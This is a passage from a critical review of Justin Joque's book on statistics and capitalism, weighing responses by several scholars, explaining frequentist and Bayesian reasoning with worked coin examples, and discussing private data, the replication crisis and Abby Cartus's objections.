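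This is a good reason for not offering a blueprint, since nobody designed the price system in advance and a detailed plan for replacing it would probably be wrong. But Joque could still offer more than he does. He could say how to tell a better objectification from a worse one without predicting which will succeed. He could also draw on history. *Is There an Alternative to Algorithmic Capitalism?* (Muldoon, 2022) quotes his claim that people can fully trace a change of this kind in how they think only once it has happened. If so, earlier changes can be traced now. Unemployment insurance, the objectification that MiDAS damaged, would be a natural choice because it protects people. It turned losing a job into a sum that the state owes the worker, which an official has to pay whatever he thinks of her.

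Muldoon, a political scientist, wrote the first of three responses that Verso published in March 2022. He asks which organisations a revolutionary mathematician would join and what they would do, and he worries that Joque shifts attention from building coalitions to disputes about knowledge. Joque doubts that the left can still rely on a single revolutionary class, but Muldoon argues that progressive politics need not fail without one. He proposes social ownership of digital services through workers' cooperatives, cities and states. Joque argues in the book that new owners who keep the old ways of thinking will "only reproduce the logic we hope to escape". MiDAS, which a public agency ran, supports Joque's argument. But it does not refute Muldoon, because he wants communities to direct services towards their own needs, and claimants had no say in MiDAS.

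The political theorist Rahel Süß also finds that Joque says very little about what the new mysteries would be. *Revolutionary Mathematics and Democratic Dreams* (Süß, 2022) applies his argument to democracy. Liberals tend to answer bad algorithms with regulation, privacy rules and published code, and she thinks they trust fair procedures too much, because a procedure can also look neutral while it settles a conflict over power. She wants people to take part in creating data and to control services such as health care, schools and transport. The Michigan case gives her view mixed support. The claimants won through an old liberal procedure, the right to a hearing, but the payments came about nine years after the first lawsuits and reached only a fraction of those accused.

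The most practical suggestion comes from the mathematician Balagopalan (2022), who would teach numbers and notation openly as useful objectifications that people made in order to understand one another. *Can We Radicalize Math Education?* begins with a puzzle from social media, 6÷2(1+2). Someone who works strictly from left to right after the brackets gets 9, and someone who reads 2(1+2) as a single quantity gets 1. They disagree about a convention for writing sums, but schools often teach the convention as if it were a fact about numbers, and punish children who do not follow it. Balagopalan's approach is close to what Joque already does at the library, where he wants students to notice the choices built into a charting program. Teachers could start using it without a revolution, though it would not change anybody's credit score soon.

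### Later remarks on generative AI

After the book came out, Joque told Baroncelli that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do produce a kind of knowledge, an average of what people have already written and drawn. He tentatively compared this to Marx's socially necessary labour time, the time it takes to make a commodity under a society's normal conditions. He also saw a distinct risk that the models would get worse. They were filling the internet with text and images that later models would learn from, and recent experiments had shown that models trained on the output of earlier ones became increasingly incomprehensible.

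So far the models have become much more capable instead. The experiments Joque mentioned are a warning about careless training, and developers can choose and check what their models learn from.

His related worry about "data pollution" does not depend on that forecast, because the web could get worse even while the models improve. He thinks capitalism may be damaging the information people live among, as it has damaged the physical environment, because companies can profit from a constant stream of poor material and may find it easier to poison a rival's data than to improve their own.

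Joque did not discuss AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI in either interview.

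## The book's history of statistics and a statistician's objections

Joque argues that statistics and capitalism are closely linked, and his argument depends on a history of how statisticians have understood probability. He starts from the view that, outside quantum mechanics, probability is not a physical thing. A forecaster may give a 70 per cent chance of rain, but tomorrow it will either rain or stay dry, so statisticians have to decide what the 70 per cent refers to. Joque follows their answers from Ronald Fisher, through Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, to Bayesians such as Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti.

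Fisher, Neyman and Pearson were frequentists, meaning they treated probability as the long-run frequency of an outcome in repeated trials. Joque told Baroncelli that a strict frequentist cannot assign a probability to a single coin flip, only to a long series of them. Someone still has to choose which flips belong to the series, so the method is less objective than it looks. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which they update as evidence arrives.

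### One coin, three approaches

A simple example, not Joque's, shows how the approaches differ. Someone flips a coin 100 times, gets 60 heads, and wants to know whether the coin is fair.

If a coin landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, Fisher would ask how surprising that result would be from a fair coin. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in only 2.8 per cent of series of 100 tosses, and he would count that as evidence against fairness. This figure, called a p-value, is the chance that a fair coin would give at least 60 heads, not the chance that the coin is fair. Joque stresses that a researcher working this way never knows anything for certain and can only keep gathering evidence that the result was not due to chance.

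Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions. For example, an inspector might toss each coin 100 times to decide whether to keep it, knowing that every coin is either fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If she discards coins that give 59 or more heads, she will discard 4.4 per cent of the fair coins and 62 per cent of the biased ones. If discarding a fair coin costs $10 and keeping a biased one costs $30, her rule costs an average of 44 cents for each fair coin and about $11.30 for each biased coin. Lowering the threshold to 57 heads would change these averages to 97 cents and $7.10, which would save money if more than about one coin in nine were biased.

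In an example Joque gave Nobbs, a steel mill is 99 per cent sure its steel meets the quality it promises. The mill can work out what the other 1 per cent will cost and include that in its expected losses, without needing to know whether a particular beam is sound.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability she gives to a hypothesis before seeing the new data. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time rather than being fair. Sixty heads are about 7.5 times as likely from the biased coin as from a fair one, so she multiplies her odds by 7.5 and gets 7.5 to 9, or a probability of about 45 per cent. If she flips the coin again, 45 per cent becomes her new prior. Someone who started at 1 per cent would reach only about 7 per cent from the same 60 heads.

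With the inspector's prices, the Bayesian should discard the coin even though she thinks it is probably fair. Keeping it would cost her an average of about $13.60, and discarding it about $5.50.

### From what is true to what is worth acting on

Joque sees this history as a move from seeking truth to judging which opinions are worth acting on. He told Nobbs that Savage had said people long thought the point of producing knowledge was to find out what is true, but it was really about "which opinions are worth something". Neyman and Pearson had already gone some way towards this view by assigning economic costs to errors. Fisher disliked their approach, and the three men attacked one another in print for decades. According to Joque, Fisher preferred the idea of a heroic scientist who finds knowledge alone in the laboratory.

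Joque does not want to return to Fisher's approach. He thinks the production of knowledge has always depended on the economy and that the Bayesians were more honest about this. He worries about who decides which opinions are valuable. In Süß's summary of the argument, statistics now produces whatever course of action the market is most likely to reward.

The coin example partly supports Joque, since the Bayesian acts against what she thinks is more likely. But she would have reached the same figure of 45 per cent if the coins had been worthless, and she could have stopped there if she had merely been curious. A Bayesian can therefore separate the question of what is true from the question of what is profitable, arguably more cleanly than Neyman and Pearson, who choose a threshold by considering the consequences of errors. Savage's theory is closer to Joque's description, because Savage derived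 people's degrees of belief from the choices they would make between actions.

Joque also argues that all of probability rests on the idea of a market and the exchange of contracts. His argument, which he explained to Baroncelli, starts from the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 70 per cent chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. She spends $1.30 on the two tickets and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. Her two probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent to protect her from Dutch books, and mathematicians can derive the other rules of probability in the same way.

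This goes too far. Joque acknowledges other ways to arrive at the same rules. The bets may also be just a vivid way to show that someone's beliefs contradict each other. A person in a society without money who held both beliefs about the rain would still be making a mistake.

He also gives a more practical reason why companies like Bayesian methods. In a passage that Hines quotes in Damage, he writes that they provide "methods and an ideology" suited to informational capitalism, in which firms profit from collecting and using information. A website wants to know whether a particular visitor will click on a particular advertisement. Joque told Baroncelli that a frequentist cannot give that one click a 2 per cent chance, but a Bayesian can, and a computer can keep updating the figure without anyone setting up an experiment. A frequentist could answer that the website can group similar visitors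 and count how often they click. Either approach would give the company a usable 2 per cent, though the two schools would disagree about what it meant.

Stalder (2025), in *Computational Culture issue ten. Special Issue*, a mailing-list discussion, credits Joque's book with introducing him to this line of thinking and adds that, however people arrive at a probability, they still have to decide how high it must be before they act. A 20 per cent likelihood may be enough for showing an advertisement, but one would hope for a much higher threshold in a system that helps decide whom to hire. The choice depends on who will be harmed by the mistakes. Stalder notes that the problem is not unique to Bayesian statistics, but he thinks it is especially urgent there because the systems are built to act immediately. His point improves on Joque's because it identifies a decision that people can argue about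 and change. In Michigan's unemployment system, the state could act on weak grounds for suspicion because the people it accused suffered most of the harm.

Joque told Nobbs that one of the greatest dangers today is that people mistake temporary, market-driven correlations for eternal truths. For example, an advertiser might find that men click on a product more than women do this year, and a reader might take this as a fact about male nature. Joque thinks this habit partly explains the return of race science and eugenics. The habit cannot be peculiar to the new statistics, however, because Fisher was a committed eugenicist.

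In the same interview, Joque said that "hyper-rationalists" had seized on Bayesian statistics, and he named LessWrong, an online community devoted to better reasoning. He said its members saw Bayesian statistics as the height of rationality and wanted to make it part of an ideal of humanity, in ways that were sometimes "obscene and problematic". He gave no examples, so the criticism is hard to judge. LessWrong also fits his thesis poorly, since people there commonly recommend Bayesian updating for holding truer beliefs as well as for making better decisions.

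### Private data and deception

Joque's argument about the ownership of data depends much less on the philosophy of probability. States used to finance a lot of data collection, including censuses. Now companies such as Amazon and Facebook hold huge private data sets and use them to make decisions. Joque calls this the enclosure of the "general intellect", Marx's term for a society's shared knowledge. Enclosure was the process by which landowners fenced off common land.

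Joque told Nobbs that enclosure changes how firms compete. Rivals that work from the same data gain by getting more out of it, but a firm with its own data may do better by misleading the others, and "one can produce more value and profit by creating fakes". Muldoon reports that the book also argues that competition keeps firms from sharing data that could help solve common problems. Companies also suppress internal research that makes them look bad and guard their algorithms as trade secrets. Joque writes that corporations now fabricate their economic conditions on a scale once thought peculiar to Soviet bureaucracy.

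Companies do have an incentive to deceive, because outsiders cannot check their claims against private data. Uber's Greyball program is a good example of such deception, but it also shows a limit to the argument. Uber could hide its cars from regulators only because it was good at identifying them. A firm with private data can benefit from knowing more while telling others less, and that does not make its own knowledge any worse.

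Joque also sees this incentive behind the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work. The explanation fits less well here, because academic scientists can build careers on striking results without selling anything, and many of the findings that failed rested on frequentist tests. Still, sharing data makes it easier for others to catch mistakes, as his argument implies.

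### Abby Cartus's objections

Abby Cartus, a statistician who works with clinical researchers, disputed most of this history in her newsletter post *Lies, damn lies, statistics, and Verso books* (Closed Form, 2024). She praised Joque's accessible explanation of neural networks but called the book's argument incoherent. She had read three of its eight chapters and looked ahead at some of the rest. Six months later, in *Sizzling with Drizzle, in this economy?* (Closed Form, 2025), she still described her review as covering part of the book. Readers can check her factual objections without the remaining chapters, but her complaints about what Joque leaves out are less certain because she had not read the whole book.

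She denies that there has been a Bayesian revolution. Frequentist methods are still the norm in many fields, and she spends her working days arguing with surgeons about what a p-value means. To explain why, she cites the statistician Bradley Efron, who argued in the 1980s that Bayesian methods are philosophically superior but frequentist ones are much easier to apply. A researcher can run a standard frequentist test without knowing much about the problem, whereas a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

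She is right about medicine. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis in trials of new drugs. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that these methods historically played a limited role in the trials that decide approval. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) explains that they let a company "borrow" data from earlier trials. The FDA expects this to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are fewer patients to study. Bayesian methods are therefore spreading in medicine partly because patients are scarce, which has little to do with the logic of capitalism.

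Joque does not think frequentism has disappeared. He told Baroncelli that introductory classes still teach it. In *Accounting for the Bayesian Revolution* (Joque, 2023), the abstract of a talk to mathematicians, he wrote that statistics was still "in the process of" giving up its belief in objective probability. His examples of Bayesian success were many of Google's algorithms, the election forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight, and automated trading. These show that the methods matter in some prominent places, but not that there has been a revolution across statistics.

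Machine learning is a more serious difficulty for Joque, because his history is meant to explain it. In a footnote to their 2018 overview of the planned book, he and Cheney-Lippold had already conceded that machine learning techniques are often not wholly Bayesian. They called Bayesianism a "spark" for a broader revolution in how people extract meaning from data and update it.

Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025), in *Situated Bayes*, illustrate the difference by taking the ten most common words in a set of nine articles and trying to predict how many of the articles each word appeared in from how often it occurred overall. Ordinary machine learning looks for the one function that makes the smallest errors, which in this case was a straight line. The Bayesian version gave a probability to every possible line, and they plotted 500 of them to show how uncertain the answer was. Developers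 usually train large neural networks in the ordinary way, which produces one set of values for the network.

If Bayesianism was only a spark, Joque needs to show what machine learning took from it beyond a general willingness to predict and revise. The comparison also weakens the suggestion that Bayesian statistics has a special affinity with capitalism. Schindler and colleagues like the 500 lines because they undermine the authority of a single answer, and Stalder thinks Bayesian methods might serve political ends very different from their present ones. Joque could welcome that possibility, since he believes that existing tools can serve emancipatory projects.

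Cartus next objects that Bayesian reasoning is older than Fisher's. Thomas Bayes worked in the eighteenth century, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later independently solved the same problem of reasoning from observed effects back to their probable causes. In her account, this was the central problem of probability until Fisher, so the recent turn to Bayes is a return to an older approach. This is a good correction to any simple story of progress from frequentists to Bayesians, and Joque weakened his own case by telling Baroncelli that Bayes worked in the nineteenth century.

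His thesis can survive the correction, though, because an old formula can acquire a new meaning. According to the 2018 overview, the book is mainly about de Finetti and Savage's subjective interpretation, which dates from the twentieth century, and in the book Joque credits Bayes's "modern interpreters" with the theory for the information age. In her 2025 post, Cartus calls de Finetti and Savage cherry-picked, and she has a point about practice. Statisticians often take their priors from published frequencies rather than private opinion. For example, someone who needs a prior for heart attacks among middle-aged men can look up how common they were in earlier studies.

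Her third objection is to a sentence in which Joque assigns Fisher's statistics to an agrarian society, Neyman and Pearson's to an industrial one, and Bayes's to the information age. Fisher developed many of his techniques at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station where he started work in 1919. John Bennet Lawes, an industrialist who had patented an artificial fertiliser, founded the station in 1843. Researchers there put different chemical fertilisers on different plots and compared the harvests. Fisher also corresponded with William Gosset, the head brewer at Guinness, who worked out how to draw conclusions from small samples.

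Cartus is clearly right that this was industrial agriculture, so Joque's sequence of societies fails at its first step. The mistake weakens his account of change more than his general claim about economics. If even Fisher's methods developed through work on fertiliser and beer, statistics was tied to industry before Neyman and Pearson treated errors in economic terms.

Cartus has since given a reason to think that such calculations can serve the public as well as a business. Her April 2026 newsletter post *A measured defense of quantification*, which is not about Joque, discusses power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. The 62 per cent in the coin example is a measure of power. She argues that researchers should calculate power, where appropriate, to show that a study is worth the participants' time and the taxpayers' money. Weighing the cost of being wrong is still an economic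 judgement, but here the public can inspect it.

Her last objection is that data and computing power explain machine learning better than metaphysics does. Companies gather enormous amounts of data from phones, social media and household devices, and have the computers to process it. In 2025 she granted that Bayesian methods were undergoing a revival, which she also attributed to computing power. The methods had always needed long, tedious calculations, which machines could now do.

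Joque had said much of this a year and a half before Cartus's review. In the abstract of his 2023 talk, he attributes the success of machine learning to cheap computing power as well as the turn towards statistical models, and says that Bayesian statistics was prohibitively difficult to use until computers became powerful enough. The two therefore disagree about how much is left for philosophy to explain. Cartus explains more simply why the methods spread when they did. Joque's ideas are more useful for explaining why institutions treat a prediction as enough reason to act when nobody can say what caused the pattern, though an institution's wish to save money may explain a good deal of that too.

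Cartus said that the growth of data and computing was a more fruitful subject for political economy than Bayesian metaphysics. Joque's argument about enclosed data addresses that subject, but she did not discuss it. She has since moved closer to that argument in *Dog and pony* (Closed Form, 2025), where she referred back to her criticism of Joque and argued that technology firms use their hold on computing power to collect rent. She drew on a paper that describes the strategy as locking in users, extracting their data and enclosing knowledge. She suggested taking money away from the technology sector and nationalising important infrastructure.
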